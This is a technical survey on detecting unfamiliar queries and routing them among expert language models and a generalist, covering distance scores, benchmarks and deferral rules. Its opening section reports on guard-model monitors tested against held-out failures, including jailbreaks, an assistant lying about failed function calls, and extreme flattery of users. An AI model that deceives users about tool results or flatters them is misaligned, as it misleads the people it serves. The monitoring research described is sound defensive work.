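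The training data of commercial guard models already covers most known kinds of failure, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. They left out seven kinds of failure and used those as test sets. Some test sets have unusual prompts, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and failed function calls that the assistant lies about. In others, only the response is unusual, such as extreme flattery of the user.

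For the distance score, they fitted a mean and covariance to the guard model's activations on safe conversations. For perplexity, they trained a separate language model on the same conversations. They then added either signal, or the average of the two, to the guard model's score:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce the guard model's recall on familiar unsafe conversations. The threshold allowed 1% of familiar safe conversations to raise an alarm. To see how often the monitors would flag something harmless but unfamiliar, they also translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. These are the results with Gemma 2 9B:

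| Monitor | Average recall on unseen failures | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five guard models | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard model and both | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The ensemble did not help because its five members gave highly correlated outputs, which could also happen in an ensemble of LoRA adapters. The OOD signals did help, and with both added, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model about 20 times larger.

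The order of the last three rows is less certain. An appendix to the paper gives 43.1% for Mahalanobis distance and 44.8% for both signals at the same threshold, so distance may have no advantage over perplexity on average. The results were also very uneven. With both signals, recall on jailbreaks rose from 46.3% to 70.0%, but on insecure code it rose only from 0.0% to 0.6%. Perplexity worked badly on function-calling deception because only a few tokens were unusual and averaging across all tokens diluted them.

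Pooling had a large effect on recall. With the guard model's last token, Mahalanobis distance raised recall by 6.0 points, to 44.8%. With other poolings, or with the pretrained model's activations, it raised recall by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because guard training acts directly on the last token. An expert fine-tuned to write answers gets no such training signal, so the result may not apply to it. The comparison also used the same seven test sets as the main results, so the 6.0-point gain may be somewhat overstated.

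The Swahili column matters most for routing. A Slovak contract question put to an English-trained law expert is the same sort of input, and routing by Mahalanobis distance would probably send nearly all such questions to the generalist, whether or not the expert could answer them. But when Feng and colleagues added only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to estimate the mean and covariance, the false-alarm rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and recall on the unseen failures stayed at 44.8%. An operator could do the same for another language its users write in, after checking that the expert handles it well.

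### Detectors that measure length

Mahalanobis distance can depend on a query's length as well as its subject. An average over few token vectors varies more than an average over many, so short queries tend to lie farther from the mean. If token vectors were independent, a six-token legal question would on average have about 33 times the squared distance of a 200-token one. Tokens in real sentences are far from independent, which makes the effect smaller, but a detector fitted to long case descriptions could still flag a legal question because it is short.

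Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested how much of a detector's apparent success comes from text length. In the four datasets used, normal text is in-distribution and toxic messages, jailbreaks, hate speech or spam are foreign. To match lengths, Saghir binned the texts by token count and drew equal numbers of normal and foreign texts from each bin. A detector that mainly responds to length should then drop to about 0.5.

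Saghir adapted one score from a method for spotting hallucinations. It combines how widely a text's token vectors scatter with how far they drift between layers. Controlling for text length reduced its AUROC from 0.919 to 0.530 on Spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on Jailbreak, where 0.5 is chance. The score had mostly been detecting length, and a developer who tested it only on the raw data would have missed this.

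Saghir's own distance score, described below, rose from 0.828 to 0.848 on Spam after matching, so matching doesn't harm every score. Matching also discards many texts. Only 30% of the Spam inputs remained for that score, so the matched figures describe the lengths that both classes share. This comparison is sensible to make for an expert before deployment, because the fine-tuning questions and the available foreign examples usually come from different datasets with different typical lengths.

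### Rankings that run backward

Saghir's other finding is more troubling because it remains after length matching. The study computes a Mahalanobis distance from nine features that summarize how a text's activations change from layer to layer, instead of from the activations themselves. Saghir fitted the mean and covariance to 200 to 250 normal texts per dataset, using the model Qwen3-0.6B.

On held-out hate speech, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, so it ranked normal messages as farther from the training data than hate speech slightly more often than the reverse. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples with the same nine features reached 0.644, which shows that the features contained useful information. The results on ToxicChat were similar, at 0.457 for the distance score and 0.656 for the classifier.

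A two-dimensional example shows the cause. Suppose four normal texts lie at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and two foreign texts lie at (1.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.9). Every normal text is 3 away from the normal mean of (0, 0), but the foreign texts are only 2.83 away, so a distance score rates each foreign text as more normal than every normal text. A classifier that adds the two coordinates separates the groups perfectly, because the sum is 4 for each foreign text and at most 3 for a normal one.

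The center of the foreign group is farther from the mean than the normal center, which is at the mean itself. But the foreign texts sit close together, while the normal ones spread out in all directions. For any group of texts $G$ with center $\nu_G$ and covariance $C_G$, the average squared distance is

$$\mathbb E_G[d^2]=(\nu_G-\mu)^{\top}P(\nu_G-\mu)+\operatorname{tr}(PC_G),$$

where $P$ is the inverse covariance of the normal reference texts and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far the group's center is from the reference, and the second measures how widely the group spreads.

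In the hate-speech test, the foreign group's first term was 0.382 higher than the normal group's, but its second term was 2.075 lower, so its average squared distance was 1.693 lower. In the spam test, both terms were higher for the foreign group, and the score worked.

To check that spread affected the ranking, Saghir moved the foreign points away from their own center until the second terms were equal. This raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545 on hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on ToxicChat. On Spam, Saghir had to move the foreign points toward their center instead, and the AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment only diagnoses the problem, because it requires knowing which texts are foreign.

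Simpler remedies also work poorly. Flipping the sign of the score would fix the results on hate speech but ruin those on spam. A typicality check, which looks for unusually small distances as well as large ones, raised the hate speech result only to about chance (0.494) in one comparison and made the spam result worse. In a later test with ironic tweets as the foreign class, the Mahalanobis-type score and the distance to the ten nearest neighbors both fell below chance, at 0.435 and 0.415, while a classifier trained on labeled examples reached 0.614.

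The evidence is limited. Saghir is a single independent researcher, the models have only 360 million to 4 billion parameters, and labeled examples guided the choice of the nine features. Some of the below-chance results, including the held-out ToxicChat result, are close enough to 0.5 to be noise. But the direction of the ranking held in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the result was also below chance, at 0.467, in a test on toxic news comments for which Saghir fixed the design in advance.

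For routing, the kind of foreign text matters more than these limits. The reversals occurred with toxicity, hate speech and irony, where the foreign texts cover the same subjects as the normal ones. On ten further datasets, Saghir found five results clearly above chance, five inconclusive, and no significant reversals. The five above chance included the topic collections AG News (0.687) and DBpedia (0.792). A law expert given recipes is closer to these cases. But the methotrexate question belongs to a narrow group of lawsuits about drug doses, which could well be more tightly clustered than the law expert's training set as a whole.

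### Whether distance answers the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that OOD detectors built on models trained for a supervised task measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution. Uncertainty-based detectors measure whether the model is unsure of its answer, and feature-based detectors measure whether the input is far from the training data in the model's feature space. Neither is the same as being OOD, so these detectors make some errors that better engineering can't remove.

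The law expert's confident answers to foreign questions illustrate the first mismatch. The second can arise because training rewards a model for keeping the distinctions its task requires. If nothing in the fine-tuning data depends on whether a disputed number is a rent or a drug dose, the two can end up with similar activations. Feng and colleagues similarly found that their monitor's activations for many unseen failures looked much like those for familiar conversations. They suggest that a model's internal representations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training.

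Li and colleagues also considered the obvious fixes, including combining uncertainty with features, using larger models or more data, and training on examples of outliers. They conclude that none of these addresses the mismatch, and that generative models, which estimate the probability of the input itself, also have fundamental limitations.

The best reply is that a detector can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly what we want to know. The distance score in Feng and colleagues' benchmark was a crude proxy, yet it improved the guard model's recall on every unseen kind of failure. A routed system should use the generalist when it would answer better, and distance from the training data can be part of the evidence for that.

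Expert language models also benefit from inheriting most of their features from pretraining on very broad text. Training a classifier from scratch on legal questions does nothing to make it represent recipes, but the law expert's base model was pretrained on many of them. Broad pretraining probably explains why domains separate so well without fine-tuning, and it makes the features less likely to lose distinctions for far-OOD queries.

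The reply is much weaker for near-OOD queries. Saghir's classifier shows that a distance score can rank foreign queries as closer to the training data than in-distribution ones, even when the features still distinguish the two. The classifier did better because it was trained on labeled examples of the foreign class, which an operator can collect only for kinds of query that someone has thought of or users have already sent.

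## Routers that can choose none of the experts

A distance score compares a query with one expert's training data. A system with experts for law, medicine and mathematics has to use several such scores to choose one of the experts or send the query to the generalist. Many routers can choose only among the experts. Those that can also choose none tend to reject out-of-distribution queries less reliably as the number of experts grows.

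### Why an ordinary classifier always names an expert

Suppose the router is a classifier with one output per expert. It computes a raw score $z_i$ for each expert and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j)}.$$

Softmax probabilities sum to one, so with three experts the top-scoring expert always gets at least a third. They also depend only on the differences between the raw scores, not on their overall level. If the contract question has raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, and the dumpling recipe has −5, −9 and −10, the law expert gets a probability of 0.976 both times, so no cutoff on that probability can separate the two queries.

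Retrieval routers compare the query with a short written description of each expert and rank the descriptions by relevance. They also always select an expert, because one description ranks first even when all of them are irrelevant.

Training doesn't correct this, because the router's training data contain only legal, medical and mathematical queries.

### Ways to add the missing answer

A developer can instead train one yes/no classifier per domain. Each classifier converts its raw score with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the results no longer have to sum to one. With the raw scores above, the law classifier gives 0.998 for the contract question and 0.007 for the recipe. The other two classifiers give even lower values for the recipe, so all three answers are no and the router sends the recipe to the generalist.

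The operator can also set a stricter threshold for every class, such as accepting an expert only if its probability is above 0.99 instead of 0.5. This catches more out-of-distribution queries but also rejects more legal queries that the law expert should handle. Both versions share a weakness, because the law classifier's negative examples are all medical or mathematical. It learns what separates law from those two fields, so it has to extrapolate when it classifies a recipe.

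A retrieval router can check whether the best expert stands out from the others by subtracting the median relevance score from the highest one. An operator who uses a language model as the router can state in the prompt that "none" is an allowed answer. This needs no training, but every query requires a model call, and the model may return an answer that isn't allowed.

The remaining option is to give the router a catch-all class. In *MoDEM*, Simonds, Kurniawan and Lau (2024) trained a 304-million-parameter classifier to sort queries into mathematics, health, science, coding and "Other". About 700,000 of the 1.7 million training items were "Other", including news articles, encyclopedia text and questions about opinions. The router was 97% accurate on held-out data from the same sources. On MMLU, which they had kept out of the training data, it was 81% accurate overall but only 52.94% accurate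 on "Other", so it sent nearly half of those questions to one of the four domain models. Simonds and colleagues give the plausible reason that a class without a concrete definition is hard to cover with training data.

The misrouting did little visible damage in that system, which scored 87.7% on MMLU, compared with 86.0% for its fallback, Llama 3.1 70B, alone. But its science and coding "experts" were both Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model that scored 86.1%, so a misrouted question could still reach a capable generalist, a protection that narrowly fine-tuned experts wouldn't offer.

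### Measuring both halves of the job

*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* introduces GQR-Bench, a benchmark covering law, finance and healthcare. It provides about 9,600 training queries for each domain and none for its seven out-of-distribution datasets. The main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the domain queries and accuracy on the out-of-distribution queries.

| Router | Accuracy on the three domains | Accuracy on foreign queries | Score | Time per query |
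|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, one yes/no classifier per domain | 95.8% | 68.9% | 80.1 | 0.09 ms |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.75 | 93.7% | 73.3% | 82.3 | 3.6 ms |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7 | 3.6 ms |
| BERT, threshold 0.99 | 99.9% | 19.8% | 33.1 | 3.5 ms |
| Similarity to example queries | 90.0% | 42.5% | 57.7 | 35 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 95.7% | 88.0% | 91.7 | 63 ms |
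| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 95.7% | 87.9% | 91.6 | 667 ms |

WideMLP is a small neural network that takes weighted word counts as input, and fastText is a simple classifier built on word vectors. Both came surprisingly close to the language models in a fraction of the time. The BERT model had a separate yes/no output for each domain and the same strict threshold as WideMLP. It sorted the three domains almost perfectly but extrapolated badly, accepting about 80% of the queries from outside them.

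The 0.99 threshold probably makes WideMLP look somewhat better than it would in practice. The benchmark has no separate foreign queries for choosing a threshold, so the comparison that favors 0.99 relies on the same queries used to compute the final score.

The choice of foreign queries matters more. Of the 13,457 foreign test items, 11,297 (84%) come from datasets of toxic comments, offensive language or hate speech. Only 2,032 general web questions and 128 questions about machine learning resemble what an ordinary user might ask outside the three domains. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a router can reject abusive text. A law firm wants that too, but it is a different problem from recognizing that a request for a recipe is out of domain.

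The accuracy on foreign queries doesn't follow those proportions, however, because it is the plain mean of the accuracies on the seven datasets. Each dataset counts equally, whatever its size, so the five abusive sets make up five sevenths of the score and the 128 machine-learning questions make up one seventh. Šléher et al. describe the average in their 2026 follow-up as weighted by dataset size, but the published figures are also plain means.

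The ranking of WideMLP, a word-count classifier, and Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, depends on how much weight the score gives to the 128 machine-learning questions. WideMLP rejected 94% of these questions, while Llama rejected only 46%. If the score used only the two harmless datasets and weighted them equally, WideMLP would get about 90 and Llama about 80. If it weighted them by size, the two would be almost level, with WideMLP at 91.1 and Llama at 91.6.

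Routers did not reliably reject foreign-language text either. With the threshold at 0.75, WideMLP accepted more than half of the Slovak texts, although its training queries came from the English-language domain sets. Safety filters cannot replace a domain check. Llama Guard 3 (8B), which detects unsafe content, flagged 93% of one hate-speech dataset but 0.1% of the web questions and none of the machine-learning questions.

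Newer language models do much better. Šléher et al. tested 22 open models, and the best, Gemma 3 27B, scored 96.0 and rejected 99% of the machine-learning questions. Many of the small models instead sent too few legitimate queries to the right domain. Granite 4 Tiny routed only 37% of them correctly, though it rejected 99.8% of foreign queries, and Llama 3.2 3B routed only 18% correctly. They attribute this mainly to models not choosing one of the four allowed labels. In a system with a fallback, users would still get an answer, but the experts would be mostly idle.

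Adding solved examples to the prompt raised Granite's accuracy on the three domains from 37% to 95%, but lowered its accuracy on foreign queries from 99.8% to 67%. Qwen3.5 2B was well balanced without the examples, but with them it accepted nearly all the machine-learning questions. A likely cause is that GQR-Bench has no foreign training queries. If the examples came from the training data, every one was a query that the model should accept.

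### Why each added expert makes rejection harder

GQR-Bench has only three domains. Suppose each expert has its own check, and each check independently accepts 5% of foreign queries. The probability that at least one of $K$ checks accepts a foreign query is

$$1-0.95^{K},$$

which is 14% with three experts and 51% with 14. To keep the total at 5% with 14 experts, each check could accept only about 0.37% of foreign queries, and a check that strict would also turn away many of its own.

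Real checks aren't independent. Experts in tax law and company law would tend to accept the same foreign queries, which makes the total lower than it would be with independent checks. If all 14 experts made exactly the same mistakes, the total would stay at 5%. But the fastText router's three classifiers together let 31% of foreign queries through. If their errors were independent and equally common, each would accept about 12%, and 14 such classifiers would together let 82% through.

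The same thing happens without separate yes/no checks. Under any rule that uses the highest of $K$ scores, a foreign query has more chances to match something as $K$ grows.

### A threshold that rises with the number of experts

Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured this effect in retrieval routers and adjusted the threshold for it. Their router computes a relevance score $s_i(q)$ between query $q$ and the description of each expert, then takes the gap

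$$g(q)=\max_i s_i(q)-\operatorname{median}_i s_i(q).$$

If the gap is larger than a threshold $T(K)$, the top-scoring expert gets the query. Otherwise the generalist does.

Suppose the router picks an expert only if the gap between the two highest scores meets a threshold of 0.10. A contract question scores 0.82 for law, 0.30 for medicine and 0.25 for mathematics. The gap is 0.52, so the law expert answers. A recipe question scores 0.24, 0.22 and 0.19. The gap is 0.02, so the generalist answers.

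The methotrexate question might score 0.61 for law, 0.58 for medicine and 0.15 for mathematics. Its gap is only 0.03, so it also goes to the generalist, even though two experts look relevant. With three experts, the median is the runner-up's score, so the rule sends ambiguous questions to the generalist as well as unfamiliar ones. With 14 experts, the median would be the score of some irrelevant field, so the same question would have a large gap and go to the law expert, which is probably worse.

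Srun and colleagues found that the gaps of foreign queries grew with the number of experts, and that a logarithm described the growth well:

$$T(K)=c_0+c_1\ln K.$$

Under this formula, going from 3 experts to 6 raises the threshold by as much as going from 6 to 12. The paper leaves the theoretical reason open, but a simple model gives the same shape. If a foreign query's scores are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean $b$, the expected gap for an odd number of experts is

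$$\mathbb E[g]=b\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac{1}{(K-1)/2}\right).$$

This sum grows roughly like a logarithm. It is $b$ for 3 experts and $2.45b$ for 13, although the query is equally irrelevant to all of them. If the scores came from a bell-shaped distribution, the gap would grow more slowly than a logarithm, so the formula doesn't hold for every score distribution. Srun and colleagues didn't test alternatives such as a square root.

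To fit $c_0$ and $c_1$, they used 100 off-topic queries and 14 experts, each representing one MMLU subject. The procedure has four steps:

1. Form every possible group of $K$ experts, for each $K$ from 3 to 8. There are 364 groups of three and 3,003 groups of eight.
2. Compute the gap of each off-topic query in each group, and take the 90th percentile of the 100 gaps. A threshold at this level would reject about 90 of the 100 queries.
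3. Average the percentiles over all groups of the same size.
4. Fit the formula to the six averages by least squares.

The fit requires no examples of legal or medical queries, and the results at 10, 12 and 14 experts test whether it extrapolates. As a comparison, Srun and colleagues calibrated a fixed threshold with three experts and left it unchanged as the pool grew. Here are the results at 14 experts:

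| Scoring model | General recall, fixed | General recall, adaptive | Specialist recall, fixed | Specialist recall, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 32.0% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| Reason-ModernColBERT | 66.0% | 93.7% | 71.6% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | 46.3% | 80.7% | 82.6% | 81.5% |

With three experts, the fixed threshold let 3% to 11% of off-topic queries reach an expert. With 14 experts, it let through 34% to 68%. The adaptive threshold raised general recall by 28 to 40 points at 14 experts and lowered specialist recall by 1 to 5 points.

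Overall accuracy reflects little of this, because the test had 1,400 in-scope queries and only 300 off-topic ones. For the bge model, accuracy rose only from 66% to 69%, while general recall more than doubled. Accuracy fell with either threshold as the pool grew, so an operator who tracked only accuracy could miss that the fixed threshold was sending 68% of off-topic queries to an expert.

The value of this trade depends on how common foreign queries are. If 100 of 10,000 queries are foreign, the adaptive threshold would catch about 40 more of them with the bge model, but about 495 in-scope queries would no longer reach the right expert. With Qwen3-Reranker-4B, it would catch 34 more foreign queries, and 113 in-scope queries would no longer reach the right expert. The generalist would still answer those in-scope queries, so the harm depends on how much worse its answers are than the expert's.

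The fixed threshold is also a weak baseline. An operator who adds an expert could score the same 100 off-topic queries against the new pool and set the threshold at the 90th percentile again. At the paper's speed of about 14 milliseconds per query for the bge model, this would take under two seconds. The new threshold would also reflect which expert was added, while the formula uses only the number of experts. The paper doesn't test this option, so its results show that the threshold has to change with the pool, but not that a formula in $K$ is the best way to change it.

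Which experts are added may matter a great deal. With the bge model and the adaptive threshold, general recall fell from 89% to 73% when the pool grew from 10 experts to 12, while the other two models in the table lost 2 points or less. The two new experts were marketing and sociology, and half of the off-topic test queries were customer questions about banking. Some of those questions may well have matched the marketing description.

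### Language models as routers, and a second domain

Srun and colleagues also gave the descriptions to six language models and instructed them to answer −1 if no expert fitted. With 14 experts, Qwen3 32B had the best overall accuracy, 86.9%, while the best retrieval model, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, reached 82.5% and ran about 30 times faster. Llama 3.1 8B sent only 26% of off-topic queries to the fallback, even though it was allowed to answer −1 and had rejected 88% of foreign queries in GQR-Bench. The two tests used different prompts and queries, so the larger number of experts may not explain the whole drop.

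With few experts to choose from, Phi-4 often added an explanation to its answer, which the test counted as an error. In a deployed system, the operator has to decide where to send a query when the router's answer is malformed, and the generalist is the natural default.

Srun and colleagues tested whether the thresholds transfer by applying the constants from MMLU, unchanged, to nine medical specialties from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The off-topic queries were now exam questions on American history, abstract algebra, business ethics and marketing. General recall for the six retrieval models ranged from 60% to 96% with three experts and from 74% to 99% with nine. Refitting the constants on MedMCQA changed little for four of the six models. With the old constants, the bge model's specialist recall was about 13 points lower than with refitted ones, and Qwen3-Reranker-4B let through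 6 to 9 points more off-topic queries.

The MedMCQA test is better evidence than the MMLU test in one respect, because its in-scope and off-topic queries were all exam questions. In the MMLU test, the in-scope queries were exam questions but the off-topic ones were short requests to banks and voice assistants, so a router could have separated them partly by style.

Choosing the right medical expert was much harder. With nine experts, the retrieval models' specialist recall was between 36% and 66%. The paper links this to the overlap between specialties. The off-topic questions were far from medicine, and neither test included a near-OOD query, such as a veterinary question put to experts in human medicine.

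The main limit, which Srun and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gaps of in-scope and off-topic queries move closer together as the pool grows. Once the two distributions overlap heavily, no threshold can separate them, so raising it rejects more in-scope queries and lowering it admits more off-topic ones. This trade-off already appears in moderate pools of 3 to 10 experts. Across all 14 retrieval models, moving the threshold from the 90th to the 99th percentile raised general recall from 92% to 99% but cut specialist recall from 85% to 75%.

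They suggest routing in two stages, first to a group of related experts and then to one member, so that each decision involves fewer candidates. They haven't tested this, and a second stage adds errors. If each stage independently rejected 10% of legal questions by mistake, only 81% would pass both.

### Should the experts judge for themselves?

The routers above make one central decision. A system can instead run the query through every expert and score each expert's suitability using its token probabilities or the query's distance from its training data. This gives direct evidence about each model, but it takes at least one pass per expert. Scores from different experts may also be on different scales, so the operator has to calibrate each expert's scores before comparing them. Each added expert also creates another chance of a false acceptance.

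Bharucha and Pandhare (2026), in *ScoutRoute*, tested a central approach that still uses a language model's internal activations. One inexpensive model, the scout, reads the query. For each expert $i$, a small probe then estimates the probability that this expert would answer correctly:

$$P_i=\sigma(w_i^{\top}\tilde e+b_i),$$

where $\tilde e$ is a compressed version of the scout's activations, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned from questions that the expert has already answered. The pool had five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including specialists in mathematics and coding, and the questions came from four benchmarks.

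Small general-purpose models were better scouts than the specialists. The probes had an AUROC of 0.90 with the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the test, 0.86 with Phi-3 Mini and 0.82 with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.72 with the mathematics specialist and 0.68 with the coding specialist. AUROC here measures how well the probes rank correct answers above wrong ones, not how well they rank unfamiliar queries above familiar ones. Fine-tuning may have weakened distinctions in the specialists' activations that didn't matter for their own subjects, though the experiment didn't test this.

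The difference was much smaller in the complete router, which had an accuracy of 68.4% with the best scout and 65.3% with the worst. These percentages fit a test set of 323 questions, in which case the two results differ by only ten questions. The router used the probes only for mathematics and coding questions. For the rest, it used the scout's average log-probability, which, as the paper defines it, is the same for every expert and so can't rank them.

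The result is limited evidence about self-judgment, because the specialists had to predict how all five models would do, whereas an expert judging itself has to predict only its own success. The probes were also trained and tested on questions from the same four benchmarks, so recognizing the benchmark was a good guide to which model would succeed. Probes of answer quality also have trouble with kinds of task absent from their training. ScoutRoute also lacks a "none" option. It supports using a cheap general model as the central judge, but doesn't directly compare this with having each expert score queries outside its domain for itself.

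### Adding and removing experts

Separate experts lose much of their ease of maintenance if every change to the pool means retraining the router on all the data.

Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *IR3DE*, avoid retraining by using ridge regression, a form of linear regression whose solution comes from a single formula. For every token $t$ in the experts' training data, let $e_t$ be its embedding and $y_t$ a vector with a 1 in the position of the expert it belongs to and 0 elsewhere. The router's weights are

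$$W=(A+\lambda I)^{-1}B,\qquad A=\sum_t e_te_t^{\top},\qquad B=\sum_t e_ty_t^{\top},$$

where $\lambda$ limits the size of the weights and $I$ is the identity matrix. Since $A$ and $B$ are sums, a developer can add an expert by adding its tokens' contribution to $A$ and a new column to $B$. To remove one, the developer subtracts the contribution and deletes the column. The router then inverts a matrix of about 1,000 by 1,000 again, and the result is identical to building it from scratch. The experts' owners can also compute their sums separately and never share the underlying text, which Gensyn's *Look Beyond One-Size-Fits-All LLMs with IR3DE*, a blog post from the company where both researchers work, presents as a main advantage.

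The router assigns each token in a query a probability for each expert, keeps the $k$ tokens whose probabilities have the lowest entropy, and lets each of them vote for its most likely expert. This filters out words such as "the", which are common in every domain. In a test with four experts, the system reached 98.4% of the performance of always using the matching expert, compared with 97.6% for a nearest-neighbor router. With another set of experts, the nearest-neighbor router was ahead, 97.9% to 95.3%. Fanì and Ersoy also report a large lead over a MoDEM-style router, but they trained that baseline with a learning rate 10,000 times higher than in the original MoDEM paper, so its low score is weak evidence against that type of router.

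IR3DE always picks an expert, because its vote always has a winner. The entropy filter may make queries outside the experts' domains harder to notice. If most words in a recipe don't favor any expert, the filter drops them, and the few words that strongly favor one, such as "grams" or "temperature", decide the vote. An operator could require a minimum confidence before accepting the winner, but Fanì and Ersoy tested no such rule, and every prompt in their experiments belonged to one of the experts' domains.

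Being able to answer "none" also makes other routers harder to update. With yes/no classifiers, a developer who adds a tax expert has to train only one new classifier, but the existing law classifier was not trained with tax questions as "no" examples and may still answer "yes" to them. A router with a catch-all class may need retraining, because tax questions that used to count as "Other" now belong to an expert. A prompted router needs only a new description, while a retrieval router needs a new description and a new threshold. *RouteGuard*, a system of specialized safety filters from *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), also avoids full retraining when an expert is added, but its developers still recalibrate the router on a small set of examples from across the system.

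### Queries that look like another expert's

A router with a "none" option can still be misled by a query's form. In *Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026), the base model reads written descriptions of 30 LoRA experts, then either chooses one or answers the query itself. On 60 handwritten queries, it chose a suitable expert 98.3% of the time, compared with 31.7% for keyword matching. Those queries contained clear signs of their domain, such as the word "regex" in a request for a regular expression.

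They then tested the router on questions from existing benchmarks. It still sent 93% to 97% of queries to the matching expert on four benchmarks with telltale words. It sent 23% of questions meant for an expert in SPARQL, a database query language, to that expert, and 1% of requests meant for a function-calling expert to that one. Most of the other queries stayed with the base model.

For many users, this is the right result. Someone who asks "Who was Caspar David Friedrich's student?" wants a name, not a database query, so the benchmark's label is a poor guide to what the router should do. The right choice is less clear for a request to find a flight, which does call for a tool. The paper also reports 95% for questions from the same SPARQL dataset in another experiment. It doesn't explain the difference, but the 23% may depend heavily on how the prompt presented the task.

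In the more serious errors, the router sent a query to an expert that handles similar-looking text. Shekar and Krishnan found that some function-calling requests went to the SQL expert because they resembled questions about database tables. The law expert would receive the methotrexate question for a similar reason. A check for unfamiliar queries is unlikely to catch these errors, because each query resembles the text that one of the experts handles.

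They also tested the system on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions for which they had trained no expert. The Qwen2.5-7B base model answered 33.8% correctly alone but only 13.1% with the router. The router could have left every question to the base model, but it sent 168 of them to an expert trained to write long explanations. That expert often failed to put its final answer in the format the scoring program required, so some of the loss reflects formatting rather than worse science. Formatting failures still matter, because other software that reads a model's output can be just as strict. A newer base model, Qwen3.5-9B, lost no accuracy with the router.

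## The rule for handing a query to the generalist

Handing a query to the generalist helps only if the generalist is more likely than the experts to answer it correctly. The rule for when to hand it over comes from an older, simpler problem, in which a classifier can decline to answer and take a fixed penalty.

### From rejecting to deferring

C. K. Chow, a pattern-recognition researcher, published the solution to that problem in 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing, and a rejection cost $d$. If the expert is right on query $x$ with probability $p_E(x)$, answering costs $1-p_E(x)$ on average. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

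$$1-p_E(x)>d.$$

In a routed system the price of rejecting isn't fixed, because the generalist then answers and may be wrong too. If the generalist is right with probability $p_G(x)$ and using it adds a cost $c$, then $d=1-p_G(x)+c$. Substituting this into Chow's rule gives

$$p_G(x)-c>p_E(x).$$

The system should defer to the generalist when the generalist's chance of being right, minus the extra cost of using it, exceeds the expert's chance of being right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule does better for two fixed models. A wrong decision loses the difference between these two values, so mistakes do little harm when the values are close.

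The cost $c$ is in units of accuracy. With $c=0.02$, the operator pays for the generalist only where it raises the chance of a right answer by more than two percentage points. Many operators have a budget instead, such as sending at most 30% of queries to the generalist. That leads to the same rule, because the best use of the budget is to defer the queries with the largest $p_G-p_E$ until it runs out, and $c$ is the gain on the last query deferred. If the router decides before any model runs, $c$ reflects the difference in price between the two models, but once the expert has answered, its price is already paid and $c$ reflects the generalist's full price.

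Whether a query is foreign is not part of the rule, so an OOD score is useful only as evidence about $p_E$ and $p_G$, which can't be observed for a new query. For example, the question about which gas plants absorb is foreign to the law expert, but handing it to the generalist gains almost nothing if both models would answer correctly.

### One system at two levels of foreign traffic

Suppose the expert is right on 90% of home queries (those in its own field) and 30% of foreign ones, while the generalist is right on 75% and 70%. The detector catches 80% of foreign queries and wrongly flags 10% of home queries. Leaving out the cost $c$, the system's accuracy is as follows:

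| Policy | 20% foreign traffic | 2% foreign traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Always the expert | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| Always the generalist | 74.0% | 74.9% |
| Perfect detection | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| The detector described above | 83.2% | 88.0% |

With 1,000 queries and 20% foreign traffic, the detector catches 160 of the 200 foreign queries. Sending these to the generalist raises the chance of a right answer by 40 percentage points, which adds 64 right answers. The detector also flags 80 of the 800 home queries, and sending those to the generalist lowers the chance by 15 points, which loses 12. The net gain of 52 right answers raises accuracy from 78.0% to 83.2%.

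With 2% foreign traffic, the same detector catches 16 foreign queries and gains 6.4 right answers, but it flags 98 home queries and loses 14.7. The system would be better off without it. For a share $\pi$ of foreign traffic, the change in accuracy is

$$0.8\times0.40\,\pi-0.1\times0.15\,(1-\pi),$$

which is zero at $\pi\approx4.5\%$.

With the same numbers, deferring a query that is foreign with probability $q$ gains $0.40q$ in expected accuracy and loses $0.15(1-q)$, so the system should defer when $q$ is above $0.15/0.55$, or about 27%. At 20% foreign traffic, 160 of the 240 flagged queries are foreign, or 67%. At 2%, only 16 of 114 are foreign, or 14%, which is below the cutoff. A stricter threshold that caught only half of the foreign queries but flagged 1% of home queries would bring accuracy at 2% foreign traffic to about 89.1%, slightly better than the expert alone.

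All of this assumes that flagged and unflagged queries of the same kind are equally hard, which is unlikely with real detectors. The home queries that a detector flags may be unusual ones, on which the expert is weaker. Suppose that at 2% foreign traffic the expert is right on only 70% of the flagged home queries, while the generalist is still right on 75%. Then sending the 98 false alarms to the generalist adds 4.9 right answers instead of losing 14.7, and accuracy rises to 89.9%. This is higher than with perfect detection, because the generalist now also gets some home queries that the expert would have answered wrongly.

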